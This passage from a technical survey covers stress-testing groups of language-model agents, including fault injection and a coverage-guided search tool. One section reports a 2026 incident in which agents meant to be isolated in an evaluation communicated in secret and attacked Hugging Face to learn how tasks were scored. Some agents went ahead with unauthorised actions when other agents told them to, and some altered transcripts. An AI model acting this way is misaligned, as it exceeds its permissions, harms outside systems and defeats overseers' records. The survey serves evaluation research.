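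For a small group, testing every fault one at a time can take fewer model calls than an adaptive search. Three agents, 50 steps and ten kinds of fault give 1,500 runs with one fault each. With logged replies, each run needs new calls only after the fault, 75 on average, so the full set takes about 112,500 calls. Because each fault is tried only once, this method can miss a fault that does harm in one run out of ten. For 30 agents, the same method takes about 11 million calls.

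### Searches for failures in groups of agents

The closest published method to adaptive stress testing for groups of agents is *coverage-guided* search, which keeps the test inputs that produce behaviour it has not seen before. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of search to 16 small applications built on AutoGen, a framework for building such groups. In one application, four agents make short videos. The director agent was supposed to end the work once the video was ready, but a setting prevented the same agent from speaking twice in a row, so the group got stuck in a loop.

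The tool first reads an application's code and has a language model write down what each agent should do, which orders of speaking are valid and how the work should end. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick an earlier test, favouring those that led to new behaviour.
2. Change the randomness setting of one agent, swap its language model, or change the order of speaking if the application allows it. The user's task stays the same, so the description of correct behaviour still applies.
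3. Run the application and record which behaviours and orders of speaking occurred.
4. Raise the weight of the earlier test and of the kind of change if anything new appeared, and lower both otherwise.

One language model then looks for failures in the logs, and a second checks its findings. The search covered 96.9 per cent of the valid interactions between agents, compared with 87.4 per cent for the best baseline. The abstract reports 56 previously unknown failures specific to groups of agents, while the introduction reports 61. The baselines found only two to six crashes, but they were not built to recognise loops or skipped steps.

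Unlike adaptive stress testing, this search rewards new behaviour instead of looking for the most likely failure, and it has no measure of how probable a test is. It also sets its changes before the run starts and cannot respond to what the agents do.

Other work covers parts of the problem. Zhou and colleagues disturb groups of agents mid-run, but on a fixed plan. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) pairs faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same input, 275 in all, to test whether engineers can locate a fault from the records. It also mentions studies that replay a run with something changed to find the agent and step responsible for a failure, much like the removal test for three aircraft. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses tree search, but over test questions for a single model. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) picks each scenario based on earlier outcomes, and notes that none of the rare-event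 methods it cites as precedents studies language-model agents.

No published study appears to apply adaptive stress testing to a whole population of language-model agents.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation collaborated in ways that a test of one agent could not have shown. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended them to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied the records at OpenAI's offices for six days and concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how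 the evaluation scored its tasks.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Testing a lone agent on an impossible task can reveal whether it keeps trying or cheats, but not how it treats a request from another agent.

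The two reports describe several behaviours that need a group. Agents divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Of 533 agents in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it, while others refused. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

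This was an accident, not a controlled comparison. METR says it cannot tell how hard the milestones were without further experiments, and the agents did not find a general way to fool the scoring in the period it studied. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read the records. The evidence that agents behave differently in a group is therefore stronger than the evidence that the group was more capable.

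The number of agents in a test matters, as well as whether they can interact. Suppose one agent in 10,000 leaves a message where others can find it. Among 30,000 agents, the chance of at least one such message is 95 per cent. In a test of 100 agents run alone, the chance is 1 per cent, and no other agent could answer. A test with 30 agents would also almost certainly miss the message, unless the search planted it as a disturbance and counted how many agents responded. The engineer would then apply the penalty for a 1-in-10,000 event once. Every outside system would have to be a simulated copy, because the July attack reached real ones.

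### Which techniques carry over

Since nobody appears to have tried these techniques on a population of language-model agents, the following judgements are inference.

Logged outputs should be the replacement for seeds that transfers best to language-model agents. They work with any hosted model, because the engineer only has to record what passes between the agents, their models and their tools. But the agents must not be able to alter the records. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though only in small tests.

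Sparse disturbances should transfer well too. Zhou and colleagues successfully applied 15,882 faults, and 80.2 per cent of them ended in a failed task, which suggests that one fault is often enough to cause failure. Some of those tasks would have failed without a fault, so the true effect is smaller.

Population-level parameters should carry over as well, and *MA-Mesh* already has one, the share of agents with corrupted prompts. The July incident suggests three more, which are the number of agents, the share of impossible tasks and the amount of reasoning each agent may do. OpenAI reports that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort were the main drivers of the incident. Testing ten settings with 20 runs each would take 300,000 calls for 30 agents over 50 steps, a fifth as many as the tree search, but 20 runs would miss most failures rarer than 1 in 20.

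Ranking failures by path likelihood transfers badly to language-model agents until engineers have a measure of likelihood they trust. Dynamic programming over pairs of agents transfers worst, because an agent's state includes everything it has read, so engineers can't fill in a grid of states and work backwards from a failure. Trained adversaries are possible but expensive. The network in the crosswalk tests learned from 0.8 million simulator steps, which would take 2.4 million calls with three language-model agents. Scores such as time to collision have no counterpart, but engineers can build an influence graph from the message log, which records who wrote to whom.

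Comparing two versions of a system, as Lee and colleagues did with ACAS X and TCAS, avoids part of the likelihood problem. An engineer could introduce the same faults at the same points in the current version of an agent group and in its planned update. A poor estimate of how likely a fault is then affects both versions alike, though each still needs enough fresh runs to distinguish a real difference from chance variation in the sampled replies.
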